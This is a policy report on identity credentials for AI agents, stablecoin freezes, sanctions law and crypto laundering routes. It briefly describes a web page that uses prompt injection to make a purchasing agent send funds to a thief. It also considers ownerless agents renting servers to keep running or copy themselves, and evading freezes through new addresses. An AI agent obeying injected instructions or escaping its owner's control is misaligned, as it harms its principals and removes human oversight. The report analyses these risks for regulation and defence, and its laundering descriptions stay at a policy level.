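Large web security companies could make credentials a requirement for agents faster than individual sellers could. Srinivasa Thumma, who co-wrote *Using KYAPay Tokens*, works for Akamai, which filters traffic for many websites. Such a company could block agents that lack credentials from all of its customers' sites, if the customers wanted it to.

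Agarwal and colleagues mainly want KYAPay to get agents into websites that currently block them as bots. If a token is missing or invalid, the website applies whatever policy it had before. KYAPay therefore gives agents with a valid token a way into sites that block all automated visitors, but changes nothing at sites that already let anyone pay. It helps agents that have a principal, and makes things harder for those without one only where sellers decide to refuse them.

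Many sellers, like the data company that charges three cents for a freight price, have no reason to check who stands behind an agent. An agent can also pretend to be a person. South notes that agents operating a web browser are nearly impossible to distinguish from their users. Web Bot Auth, another proposal at the IETF, would let a platform sign its agents' web requests. This would help honest platforms identify themselves, but a dishonest one could leave out the signature.

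#### Careless issuers

A token can be only as reliable as the identity check behind it. Agarwal and colleagues let an issuer start with as little as an email check and ask for more when a seller requires it. The agent's platform can also supply the identity details, with the issuer only attesting to them.

Agarwal and Jones say that issuers should list the methods they used, if they know them, but the field is optional. Without it, two customers may both have tokens marked "verified" even though one showed a passport and the other clicked a link in an email. A seller can require proof of a document check and a face scan before checkout, as in one of the companion draft's examples.

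Each seller also has to decide which issuers to trust. The July draft compares issuers to certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. Browser makers keep lists of acceptable certificate authorities and remove those that misbehave. No equivalent exists yet for KYAPay issuers, and Agarwal and colleagues call this an open problem. An issuer that competes for customers may be tempted to make its checks quick and easy, which would also suit launderers.

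#### Lent credentials

Agarwal and colleagues warn that people could collect long-lived tokens and resell them. Short lifetimes and agent keys make this harder for a thief, but they do little against a willing accomplice, who can pass the issuer's check with a genuine passport and then request fresh tokens for somebody else's agent every five minutes.

If an accomplice lends their identity to agents that buy from 200 shops, each shop sees a different pseudonym, and only the issuer can tell that the pseudonyms all belong to the same customer. Sellers would therefore find it hard to notice the arrangement, although the issuer's records would identify the accomplice, as a bank's would.

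Banning a customer is difficult for the same reason. Agarwal and Jones require a different pseudonym for each agent platform, so a customer banned by a shop could return unrecognized through another platform. The shop could insist on a name, or report the customer to the issuer and hope that it acts. The July draft allows for such reports but doesn't define how to send them or what evidence they need.

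#### Sub-agents

An agent that plans a conference might hire one sub-agent to book rooms and another to order food. Each needs some of the main agent's authority, but the one ordering food shouldn't be able to spend the hotel budget. South describes two ways for an agent to pass on only part of its authority.

The main agent can request a narrower credential for each sub-agent from a central server. This takes time, but the server records every credential and can cancel them. Alternatively, the main agent can use a token format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting a server. This suits fast-moving networks of agents, but if the user withdraws the main agent's permission, there may be no immediate way to cancel copies that sub-agents have already passed on.

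South suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used. If a sub-agent may make ten payments of up to 20 dollars, it can lose at most 200 dollars before anyone cancels the credential.

With KYAPay, a careless main agent could give a sub-agent its bearer token, and the seller would then attribute the sub-agent's purchase to the main agent. The principal's name would still be correct, which matters most for legal responsibility, but the seller couldn't tell which agent had caused a problem.

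The link breaks completely when the main agent pays an outside agent in stablecoins. The outside agent has a different principal, or none, and the payment doesn't include the credential. KYAPay can identify sellers too, but if a seller hasn't registered with the issuer, the issuer records only what the buyer has claimed about it. A verified customer could therefore pay 15 dollars to a "seller" that nobody has checked, such as an accomplice's wallet.

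### Privacy and exclusion

The traceability that investigators want could also show where a person shops, what they read and which services their agents use. South describes this conflict between accountability and privacy as deep.

KYAPay gives each seller a different pseudonym for the same customer, so that sellers can't combine their records without the issuer's help. This doesn't protect customers from the issuer, which has to record every token it creates and the seller it was for. Anyone who receives a token can read it, because the issuer signs tokens but doesn't encrypt them. Agarwal and Jones defend this by arguing that several security systems may need to read a token on its way to the seller. To protect the contents, they rely on encrypted connections and on leaving out unnecessary details.

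An agent could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that it has permission to make a purchase without revealing whose agent it is. South considers this promising but says it will be hard to combine with existing identity standards and regulations. An exchange that must screen names against a sanctions list, for example, needs either the name or a trustworthy proof that somebody else has screened it.

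The other objection is that KYA could divide the web in two. South thinks websites might give identified agents wide access and restrict anonymous ones. This could disadvantage people without official documents, people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and developers whose home-made agents no well-known issuer will vouch for.

Supporters of KYA can reply that many websites already block agents, so a credential lets in more people than it keeps out. They can also point out that if a check required only an email address, somebody without a passport could still use an agent to read articles or compare prices.

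An agent with no owner might also get an email address. Sellers could ask for stronger proof only when an agent tries to spend money, which would keep most of the web open to everyone. But people without documents could then use agents only to look for things, not to buy them.

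## What stablecoin issuers can freeze, and what they cannot

A know-your-agent credential matters only if the seller asks for it. But a stablecoin's issuer can stop a payment that both the buyer and seller want, because every transfer runs on the issuer's smart contract.

### Deny-lists, burning and reissuing

The contracts for USDC and USDT each contain a deny-list of addresses. Whenever someone attempts a transfer, the contract checks the list and blocks the transfer if the sender is on it. The issuer can add an address without knowing the holder's name or private key.

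An issuer freezes an address by adding it to the list. The tokens still appear in the holder's balance, but the holder can't send or redeem them. FATF distinguishes this from blocking, in which the issuer rejects a particular transaction without necessarily freezing the whole wallet. A freeze covers only the issuer's own token, so the holder of a frozen USDC balance can still spend any ether at the same address.

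The deny-lists differ in what they block. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021), a comparison of company-run crypto services with those that run on smart contracts, found that a listed address could no longer send either token but could still receive USDT. An agent that didn't check whether its address was listed could keep earning USDT it couldn't spend.

Some issuers can also burn tokens, which permanently removes them from an address. Issuers sometimes then create the same number of new tokens at a different address to repay a victim of crime, according to FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). (OFAC, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, runs US sanctions.) This is the closest a stablecoin payment comes to a chargeback, although the original transfer stays on the blockchain and repayment depends entirely on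 the issuer.

An allow-list is much stricter because only approved addresses can use the token. FATF describes a Swiss plan for a franc stablecoin under which a bank or crypto service provider would verify the holder of every wallet, including unhosted ones, before the wallet could send or receive payments. An agent could still hold the keys, but somebody would have to pass an identity check first, much as with a bank account. FATF finds that issuers use deny-lists more often, and warns that allow-lists may drive away people who want privacy.

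### From a request to a freeze

Suppose a malicious web page tricks a company's purchasing agent into sending 50,000 USDT to a thief's unhosted wallet. A successful freeze would go roughly as follows.

1. The company notices the loss and finds the thief's address on the blockchain.
2. It reports the theft to the police, who ask Tether, the company that issues USDT, to freeze the address.
3. Tether reviews the request.
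4. Tether signs a transaction that adds the address to the deny-list.
5. Validators add this transaction to the blockchain, and from then on the contract rejects any transfer from the address.
6. If a court orders it, Tether burns the 50,000 USDT and issues the same amount to the company.

The fifth step takes only seconds or minutes on the blockchain. The first three could take days, because people have to notice the theft, write to each other and make decisions. The thief can move the money any time before the freeze takes effect.

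Little public data exists on how long these steps take, but the balances of frozen addresses give some idea of how often issuers act too late. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026), a study of freezes by Tether and Circle, calculated each address's balance just before its freeze. About a fifth of the USDT addresses and a quarter of the USDC addresses held less than $1,000, and many of those were empty.

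This figure isn't a failure rate, because an issuer may bar an empty address so that a sanctioned group can't use it again, and an address that held $5,000 when it was frozen may have sent out a million the day before. FATF describes a case from Singapore in which two wallets at a licensed payment firm had received about $6.15 million in USDT from an outside wallet that was on the deny-list. A wallet on the deny-list can't send tokens, so the $6.15 million must have left before the freeze.

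Moving money many times doesn't necessarily put it out of authorities' reach. In June 2025, US prosecutors filed a complaint claiming more than $225.3 million in stablecoins, which they alleged were proceeds of investment fraud. According to FinCEN and OFAC, the complaint described a laundering network that had carried out hundreds of thousands of transactions.

### What Tether and Circle have frozen

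In 2021, *CeFi vs. DeFi* counted 449 Ethereum addresses on Tether's deny-list and eight on Circle's. No address was on both lists. Tether had also destroyed 43.97 million USDT. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* gives much higher counts for 2026 and analyses some of the addresses in detail.

| | USDT (Tether) | USDC (Circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the deny-list | 2,418 | 341 |
| Addresses analysed in detail | 1,990 | 123 |
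| Amount frozen at those addresses | $1.41 billion | $108 million |
| Average per address | About $709,000 | About $880,000 |
| Matches with the US sanctions list | 26 | 15 |
| Further matches with US court records | 121 | 18 |
| Addresses that behaved like phishing wallets | 431 | 30 |
| Empty when frozen | 146 | 23 |
| Not empty, but under $1,000 | 250 | 7 |

*StableAML* (2026), a paper on detecting laundering with machine learning, cites much larger totals from another study, over $4 billion in frozen USDT and more than $1 billion in frozen USDC. That study may have covered more blockchains or counted differently. The lower figures are safer to use for the addresses in the table, but they probably understate the total the two companies have frozen. According to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), Tether's largest freeze came in January 2026, when it blocked wallets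 linked to Venezuela's state oil company that held $182 million.

Tether has barred about seven times as many addresses as Circle. Only 7 percent of the USDT addresses in the detailed analysis match a US sanctions listing or court record, compared with 27 percent of the USDC addresses. This suggests that Tether acts more often than Circle on informal police requests or its own judgement, without waiting for a formal legal reason. The evidence is indirect, though, because sealed cases and foreign police requests wouldn't appear in either record.

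When the US government sanctioned the crypto service Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle promptly froze USDC at the listed addresses, but Tether said it would wait for law enforcement to ask. In December 2023, Tether began freezing wallets on the US sanctions list without a specific request.

Outsiders can see every freeze on the blockchain, but not the reason for most of them. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* points out that Circle's terms give it the right to freeze USDC at what it calls "Blocked Addresses". The paper finds that this kind of control allows a fast response, but that leaving it to an issuer's discretion raises questions of legitimacy for people who treat stablecoins as neutral money.

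### The law as of December 2026

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, requires licensed issuers of payment stablecoins to be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law. Issuers must also be able to carry out a "lawful order" to seize, freeze or burn tokens or prevent their transfer, and must comply with any such order they receive.

The Treasury proposed detailed rules on April 8, 2026 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the duty to block and freeze would cover the secondary market as well as an issuer's direct customers. However, issuers wouldn't have to report suspicious activity on the secondary market. Circle could therefore see a strange pattern of transfers between two agents' wallets and not have to report it.

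Sanctions are an important exception, because issuers would need controls that identify and stop transactions that may violate them, including on the secondary market. Carlisle, who works for the blockchain analytics firm Elliptic, notes that issuers could still be liable if sanctioned parties use their tokens, so regulators expect them to use analytics software. An issuer would therefore have to monitor the whole market for sanctions violations, but would not have to report other crimes it found. An agent that paid a sanctioned address would be more likely to attract attention than one that laundered the proceeds of an ordinary fraud.

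In June 2026, FinCEN and the banking agencies proposed that stablecoin issuers run identity checks only on their direct customers. They provisionally rejected a "global" requirement to check every holder as unfeasible, according to *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026). An agent that gets its USDC from other agents would stay outside these checks.

The Treasury's anti-money-laundering rule appears not to be final yet. On October 21 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a final rule on matters such as reserves and redemption, but it left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*). By November 19 the Treasury had sent its rule to the White House for final approval (Keely 2026, *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*).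 On November 27, Arnold & Porter's *Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026) still described the money laundering and sanctions requirements as the subject of a separate rulemaking.

The duty to obey lawful orders comes from the Act itself, which takes effect on January 18, 2027. From that date, nobody may issue a payment stablecoin in the United States without a licence, and some restrictions on foreign stablecoins begin. According to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), crypto service providers will have until July 18, 2028 to stop dealing in stablecoins that don't comply. This matters for Tether, which is based in El Salvador. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the Act lets foreign issuers register.

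In the European Union, a stablecoin tied to a single currency such as the dollar counts as an e-money token. Only banks and electronic money institutions may issue one, and both already have anti-money-laundering duties. A token tied to something else, such as a basket of currencies, falls under different rules, and issuing one doesn't by itself create anti-money-laundering duties. Regulators can still refuse to authorise an issuer whose business model carries a serious risk of money laundering.

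### New addresses and other tokens

An issuer can only freeze an address that somebody has linked to wrongdoing, and a new address has no history. Garantex, a crypto exchange under US sanctions, allegedly moved its stablecoins to a new wallet every day so that analytics firms wouldn't recognise its wallets. FinCEN and OFAC cite this allegation from an indictment of two people who ran the exchange. An agent could do the same for very little money.

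But each move is recorded publicly, so investigators who know the old address can usually trace the money to the new one, unless something along the way hides the connection. Moving to a new address therefore gives the holder time, which can be enough to exchange the tokens for something the issuer can't freeze.

One such token is DAI, a stablecoin backed mainly by other assets that users lock in smart contracts. FATF warns that Tether's freezes of addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in mid-2025 may encourage sanctioned Iranian entities to move to stablecoins such as DAI, which has no freeze function. FATF doesn't report that they have done so on a large scale.

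Most criminals seem to have stayed with tokens that an issuer can freeze. FATF cites a Chainalysis estimate that stablecoins made up 84 percent of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025. Stablecoins backed by crypto, like DAI, account for about 3 percent of all stablecoin activity. Even the higher estimates of what Tether and Circle have ever frozen add up to about $5 billion, less than 4 percent of one year's illicit stablecoin transactions. The comparison is rough because the same dollar can appear in several transactions, but it helps explain why the risk of a freeze hasn't driven more criminals away.

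Launderers also have a practical reason to accept that risk. FATF says that the unlicensed brokers who turn criminals' crypto into cash typically want stablecoins, and names USDT as a common choice. A launderer might hold DAI or ether for months and still need USDT on the day of the sale. The issuer then has another chance to freeze the money, if it knows which address to watch.

The GENIUS Act may not close this gap. Mayer Brown explains that, under the Act's definition, a payment stablecoin must have an issuer obliged to redeem it for a fixed amount of money. A token that smart contracts create, with no company obliged to redeem it, might fall outside that definition. If so, the 2028 ban on non-compliant payment stablecoins wouldn't apply to it, even though it would be among the hardest tokens to freeze.

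#### Pools and wrapped tokens

Even a token with a freeze function can be hard to freeze once it is mixed with other people's money. Many decentralised exchanges keep tokens in a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds many users' deposits and trades against them. If a thief puts stolen USDT into a pool and takes out ether, the USDT belongs to the pool. *CeFi vs. DeFi* points out that Tether could freeze the pool's address, but this would also affect every innocent user of the pool, and freezing the thief's old address would achieve nothing. The paper argues that this gives thieves a reason to use pools.

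Bridges, which connect different blockchains, can create a similar problem. Some lock USDC in a contract and issue a "wrapped" token on another blockchain as a claim on it. Circle controls the locked USDC but not the wrapped token, so it may be unable to freeze one holder's claim without freezing everyone's. FATF lists wrapped tokens as a weakness in issuers' controls.

Sometimes the bridge's operators can intervene instead. After hackers attacked Balancer, a decentralised exchange, in November 2025, the board that governs the Gnosis Bridge temporarily halted withdrawals of USDC and several other tokens, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*. The halt kept assets from draining away, but it also stopped honest users from withdrawing theirs.

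### Tornado Cash, a program with no controller

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts that makes crypto harder to trace. Many users deposit the same amount, for example one ether each, into a shared pool. A user can later withdraw one ether to a new address by proving cryptographically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. An observer can see all the deposits and withdrawals but can't match them with certainty. Nobody, including the developers, can change or shut down the main pool contracts.

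The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to deal with its smart contracts, but the contracts kept running. Circle could freeze USDC deposited in them, but ether has no issuer that could freeze it.

The sanctions still had a large effect. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) cites earlier research that found activity on Ethereum dropped dramatically and companies running important parts of the network changed their behaviour. The 2025 study also covers two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon.

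In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts. The sanctions law lets the government block foreign "property", and the court held that the contracts weren't property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025, but use recovered only partly, which *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* attributes to habit and continuing legal uncertainty.

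The government could discourage people from using the contracts, but it couldn't turn them off. An agent might be harder to discourage than a person, since it can't go to prison and may not take the law into account. If the agent acts for someone, that person could still be prosecuted. An agent that acts for no one would still depend on companies for computing power and internet access, and the threat of sanctions could deter those companies from serving it.

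The ruling concerned a program that nobody can alter, so it wouldn't automatically protect an AI agent. Most agents have an operator who can change or stop them, and their wallets contain tokens that somebody could own. A court would probably find it easier to treat a USDC balance as property than code with no owner.

### Circle's power over agents

Because nearly all measured x402 payments use USDC, Circle is currently in a strong position to stop agents from paying. If it put an agent's address on the deny-list, the agent's next attempt to buy a freight price for three cents would fail when the facilitator simulated the transfer. The seller would withhold the data without needing to know anything about the agent or why its address was frozen.

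If an issuer put an agent's address on a deny-list, the agent would lose the money held there, but it could create a new address and start earning again within seconds. Only an allow-list, or sellers who insist on credentials, could keep the agent out of the market.

An agent that spends its income immediately has little to lose from a freeze. The average USDC address in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* held about $880,000 when Circle froze it, while most x402 payments are for a few cents. Police are unlikely to ask Circle to freeze an agent's last $200. Freezing is much more useful against a large theft or an agent that has saved enough to rent a lot of computing power.

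An issuer also needs a reason to freeze an address. Theft and sanctions are reasons, but an agent whose owner has died may only be selling translations and paying for its server. It is unclear which law those payments would break, so a court might have no grounds to order a freeze. Circle might be able to freeze the agent's address under its own terms, but it would first have to learn that the address belonged to an agent with no owner.

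#### Wrongful freezes

Circle could try to catch more agents by freezing whole groups of linked wallets, like those that Ling and colleagues found on Base. But if it mistook a custodial firm's wallets for a launderer's, it could stop thousands of agents that had done nothing wrong.

Agents may also be unusually likely to receive money from crime, because many accept payment from anyone without a human checking it. A thief could use stolen money to buy data from an honest agent, and screening software might then flag the agent's address. A person whose address is frozen by mistake can call a lawyer, but an agent might keep trying the same payment until its owner noticed.

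Such mistakes can be difficult to correct. By 2021, Tether had removed only eight of the 449 addresses on its Ethereum deny-list. Perhaps nearly all the other freezes were justified, but so few of the reasons are public that nobody outside the company can check.

#### Dependence on one issuer

Relying on Circle also exposes agents to risks unrelated to crime. In March 2023, USDC briefly fell below 90 cents after part of its reserves became stuck in the failed Silicon Valley Bank. A similar fall today would simultaneously affect almost every agent that uses x402. A government could also press Circle to freeze payments for political reasons, and most agents would have no other widely accepted token ready.

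Agents could spread their money over several licensed stablecoins, all of which would have a freeze function under the GENIUS Act. If an agent divided 1,000 dollars equally among five issuers and one froze its share by mistake, the agent would still have 800 dollars to spend. But if a thief split 1,000 stolen dollars the same way, police would have to persuade all five issuers to freeze it, and the thief could move the rest after the first freeze.

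## Turning stablecoins into bank money, goods and labour

An issuer can freeze a holder's money only while it is in stablecoins. When the holder tries to sell or spend them, other businesses decide whether the transaction goes through. These are usually an exchange and a bank if the holder wants dollars, but there may be only the seller if the holder pays for something directly.

### What a regulated exchange checks

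Suppose an agent has earned 2,000 USDC translating documents, and its owner wants to pay her rent with it, but her landlord only takes bank transfers. She opens an account at a crypto exchange, which has to identify her much as a bank would, and tells the agent to send the tokens there.

According to FATF's March report on stablecoins, regulated firms that exchange stablecoins for ordinary money must collect customer information, screen for sanctions and follow the Travel Rule where it applies. Many also use blockchain analytics software to check whether the tokens have passed through addresses linked to thefts or sanctioned groups. If nothing looks wrong, the firm pays dollars into the owner's bank account, and the bank may ask its own questions.

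Exchanges also watch how their customers behave. An Indian exchange noticed a group of customers who only deposited USDT, sold it immediately and withdrew rupees. Their IP addresses were in Southeast Asia, and several had logged in from the same device. The exchange phoned them and got no answer, but eventually reached 21 through a messaging app. India's financial intelligence unit found that Indians working in scam centres, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were using this route to send their pay home. It located 241 users in and around the Cambodian centres.

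Honest agents could produce much the same pattern. A company that runs agents for 200 customers might log in to all 200 accounts from one server, deposit USDC every evening and immediately withdraw dollars. To tell the difference, the exchange can phone the customers. If a customer has never heard of the account, somebody has probably used their identity without permission.

The checks can also fail when the customer is real, because an exchange may know who its customer is without knowing where the money came from. In a Canadian case that FATF describes, a drug network bought ether at a regulated exchange, swapped it for USDT and USDC on services that didn't ask for identification, and moved it through a shell company's wallets. Some of the money went back through a regulated exchange to the criminals' bank accounts as "investment proceeds".

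FATF (2026) describes a Spanish case in its July *Targeted Update* on crypto rules. A fraud network allegedly laundered about 460 million euros from more than 5,000 victims, partly through exchange accounts in different names. Each account could have passed its identity check.

### The Travel Rule between two exchanges

If the agent's owner pays a supplier who uses another exchange, both exchanges have to know who the owner and the supplier are. This requirement comes from the Travel Rule, which extends to crypto what banks already do with wire transfers.

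1. The owner tells her exchange who the supplier is and which exchange the supplier uses.
2. Her exchange checks the supplier's name against sanctions lists.
3. It sends the other exchange a message with both names, the account or wallet numbers, and a further detail about the owner, such as her address.
4. It sends the tokens.
5. The supplier's exchange makes sure that the name matches its own customer, screens the owner's name, and credits the supplier's account.

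The message goes through a separate, secure channel because anyone can read the blockchain. Either exchange can stop the payment, and both keep records that police can request later.

If an agent orders the transfer from a custodial wallet, the message includes the name of the wallet firm's customer, here the agent's owner. The rule doesn't require anyone to disclose that software made the decision. The name is probably enough for police who want to find the owner, but it is less useful to a supplier's exchange that wants to know whether the owner knew about the payment.

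The rule also depends on both firms following it. An exchange in a country without a Travel Rule may have no way to receive the message, or may ignore it. The sending exchange then has to choose between refusing its customer's transfer and sending the money with one side unchecked.

### Money from an unhosted wallet

The owner's original transfer, from the agent's wallet to her exchange, involves only one firm. The exchange has to ask her for the details because there is no sending firm to provide them.

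FATF lets countries require less information about transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros, but the European Union doesn't make that exception. Its Transfer of Funds Regulation, which has applied to crypto since December 30, 2024, requires exchanges to collect the sender's and recipient's names even for a transfer of one euro. When more than 1,000 euros moves between a customer's account and an unhosted wallet, the exchange must also assess whether the customer owns or controls the wallet.

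An exchange can do this by asking the customer to sign a message with the wallet's key or to send a small, specified sum from the wallet. The translation agent could do either in a second, because it has the key. This is convenient for an honest owner, but the test shows only that the customer can get whoever holds the key to sign. A person hired to pose as the owner of an ownerless agent would also pass if the agent cooperated.

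The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, will ban crypto service providers from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that let customers hide their transactions, for example with coins designed for that purpose. Exchanges that already identify every customer will have little to change.

The ban covers accounts at firms, so it doesn't make unhosted wallets illegal. It also doesn't cover companies that supply wallet software but have no access to their users' keys. An agent in Europe could therefore keep its own wallet, receive USDC from other agents and spend it with any seller who accepts it. The new rule would affect the agent only when it, or somebody acting for it, asked a regulated firm to hold or exchange the money.

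### Brokers and offshore firms

People who can't pass these checks, or don't want to, have to find a buyer who doesn't require them. That buyer may be an over-the-counter (OTC) broker, who trades with customers directly instead of matching orders on an exchange. Some brokers are licensed, but FATF is concerned about the unlicensed ones, particularly those that advertise few or no identity checks. They appear near the end of most of the routes in its March report, whether the money comes from fraud, drugs or North Korean hacking.

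A broker who takes stablecoins then has to sell them to somebody else. Many people, such as savers in countries with unstable currencies, want them for lawful reasons. The original holder avoids an identity check by transferring the tokens to the broker, who may have to pass one or can sell to buyers who don't ask for one.

Offshore firms serve customers in countries where the firms have no legal or physical presence. This can be legitimate, but FATF reports that some choose a home country with weak rules, skip much of the identity check and use the savings to offer better prices. Some advise customers on how to get around restrictions in their own countries.

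Offshore firms still need access to ordinary money. Some get it by posing as a single retail customer at a licensed exchange and passing their own customers' money through the account. The exchange then identifies one customer but none of the people whose money passes through. An agent platform that sold its users' stablecoins through a single account would also put many people behind one customer, even if it were honest and had checked every user. The exchange would have to find out what kind of business the platform was.

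The Huione Group, a Cambodia-based financial conglomerate, shows how large this kind of service can become. Authorities cited by FATF say it laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin and marketed it as immune to freezing. In October 2025, the US Treasury moved to cut the group off from American banks.

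Countries can also warn the public about an offshore firm, have its app removed from app stores, or stop local banks from dealing with it. Losing access to local banks probably matters most to a firm that promises its customers bank money. But a country first has to claim authority over a company based elsewhere. Of the 114 jurisdictions that answered FATF's question about this, 50 require a licence only if the firm is set up or located there. Another 39 also require one from some firms abroad.

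### How widely countries apply the rules

FATF's July update is based on a survey of governments and on the results of its formal assessments. The two give rather different impressions.

| Measure | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Say they have passed Travel Rule laws | 91 of 109 (83%) |
| Have such laws but no related findings, directives or enforcement | 55 of 91 (60%) |
| Say they require crypto service providers to have a licence or register | 95 of 130 (73%) |
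| Have licensed or registered at least one | 76 of 130 (58%) |
| Fully or mostly meet the standard for preventive measures, including the Travel Rule, in formal assessments | 43 of 149 (29%) |
| Have imposed licensing or registration on decentralised finance | 4 of 142 |
| Have licensed or registered any such service | 2 of 142 |

FATF says in its summary that "almost half" of the jurisdictions with Travel Rule laws haven't taken supervisory or enforcement action, but the figure is 60 percent by its own count. FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new for much enforcement, and that some supervisors may be working with firms to fix problems first.

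The 83 percent also leaves out many jurisdictions. FATF and its regional partners cover 205, of which 58 didn't answer the survey, and FATF assumes those 58 have made no progress. The 91 jurisdictions with Travel Rule laws are 44 percent of all 205. Some of the others ban crypto firms altogether, so they don't need the rule.

Governments filled in the survey themselves, and nobody checked their answers. The assessments are more independent but can be years old. In both sources, many more governments have a law than use it.

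FATF publishes a table of its members and other jurisdictions with large crypto sectors, which together account for about 97 percent of global crypto activity. Most of them report having a Travel Rule, but a launderer can move money through a jurisdiction that has none. The table lists Cambodia, where Huione was based, as having no Travel Rule, and assessors rated the country non-compliant with the crypto standard in 2021.

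The figures are weakest for decentralised finance. Forty-four jurisdictions say their safeguards apply to it, yet 132 of the 142 respondents haven't identified any decentralised service on their territory that the standard covers. Only one has taken enforcement action. An agent can therefore swap USDC for ether on a decentralised exchange with little chance of dealing with a regulated firm. But a smart contract can't make a bank transfer, so to pay rent in dollars, the agent's owner would still need an exchange, a broker or a person willing to buy the ether.

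### The Bybit theft and a better result

Chainalysis counted $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025, less than 1 percent of all the activity it could attribute. Stablecoins made up 84 percent of illicit volume but 30 percent of all transaction volume on blockchains that year, so criminals seem to prefer them more than other users do.

FATF puts stablecoin trading volume at $156 billion for one 24-hour period in October 2025. That is slightly more than the illicit total for the whole year, although trades on exchanges and transfers to criminal addresses aren't quite comparable. The illicit figure is also a minimum, because Chainalysis can count only transfers to addresses it has already linked to crime.

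In the year's largest theft, North Korean hackers took $1.46 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit in February. They moved the money, most of it in ether, through mixers, bridges and more than 125,000 wallets. An investigator spending one minute on each wallet would need about 260 eight-hour days. Software does most of the tracing, but people still have to decide which exchange or issuer to contact and persuade it to act.

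FATF writes that North Korean launderers often convert stolen money into USDT and then sell it through brokers or platforms that connect buyers and sellers directly. By mid-2025, authorities and companies had recovered only about 3.8 percent of the money stolen from Bybit, or $55 million. Investigators could see the money and count the wallets, but they couldn't stop it in time or they found it in places where nobody would cooperate.

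In June 2025, US prosecutors sought forfeiture of $225.3 million in stablecoins from fraud. That laundering network had also used hundreds of thousands of transactions, so complexity alone doesn't explain why this case went better than the other. A more important difference is that an issuer could freeze the stablecoins, while nobody can freeze ether. The forfeiture claim doesn't itself refund the victims, who may wait years for a court to divide the money.

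Both cases involve sums large enough to attract the FBI's attention. An agent that moved $2,000 through a broker would probably go unnoticed by investigators, whichever token it used.

### Paying suppliers in stablecoins

A holder who can buy what they want with stablecoins doesn't need an off-ramp at all.

North Korea's purchases of military equipment and copper with USDT are the clearest examples in FATF's March report. The 221 General Bureau, the country's main arms trader, was behind them. It has been trying to use stablecoins for payment since at least 2023, according to an international team that monitors sanctions.

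Iranian buyers have used crypto to buy drone components and other advanced equipment, and Iran has begun to accept it as payment for weapons. Drug traffickers also pay foreign chemical suppliers in stablecoins. FATF says the stablecoins from those deals are quickly converted into local currency or put back into drug production.

As in the last example, buying directly with stablecoins usually shifts the off-ramp from the buyer to the seller. A supplier with wages and taxes to pay has to turn at least some of the stablecoins into local money. A chemical company with real invoices may find it much easier to satisfy an exchange than a trafficker would, which makes it a convenient place for the money to leave.

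These cases prove that stablecoins are used for large purchases of physical goods, but they provide much less evidence about whether an anonymous program could make one. The people who sell weapons to North Korea have a fairly good idea who their customer is, and North Korea has officials and ships. A copper dealer who received an email from an unknown AI agent would probably want to know where to deliver several tonnes of metal and who would receive it.

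There is still little data on direct purchases. In FATF's July survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated transfers without an intermediary as high risk, but only 31 of 133 said they collect and assess data on them. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, attributes the stablecoin market's size mainly to crypto trading and doubts that payments explain much of it.

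### Data, software and servers

Digital services are the easiest thing for an agent to buy, because the seller can deliver them to the same program that paid.

Circle's *Agent Marketplace* is a catalogue of services that accept USDC over x402. Agents pay per request and don't need an account or access key. Circle continuously checks the sellers' receiving wallets against sanctions lists. A facilitator may also check the buyer's address when it handles the payment.

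InsumerModel sells access to an online service and lets an agent buy the access key itself. The agent sends at least 5 dollars in stablecoins and submits the transaction number. The service confirms the payment on the blockchain and returns a key with credit on it. The company advertises that this requires no email, credit card or human approval. It uses the sender's wallet address as the customer's identity.

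Larger companies have made this easier for sellers. Stripe's *Machine payments* lists a minimum of 50 cents for card payments by agents and one cent for payments in USDC. A seller charging three cents a query can therefore take individual payments through this service in USDC but not by card. The seller has a Stripe account in its own name, but the agent may have only a wallet.

All three pages describe what agents can buy but not how many agents have bought it, and they come from companies that profit from those purchases. The best independent evidence of actual purchases is still the study of x402 on Base by Ling and colleagues, which could trace only about $188,000 in payments to services in Coinbase's catalogue over nine months.

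#### Servers

A server is a more serious purchase than a freight price because an agent that can rent one could keep running after its owner stopped paying, or run a second copy of itself.

Some promoters already describe agents as supporting themselves. Banyan Hill's *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, an investment newsletter, mentions a platform called Conway that gives AI systems their own wallets and lets them spend without a person approving every step. An agent could use such a wallet to pay a hosting bill, but this doesn't establish that any agent has supported itself without somebody who set up the wallet, chose the server and could turn both off.

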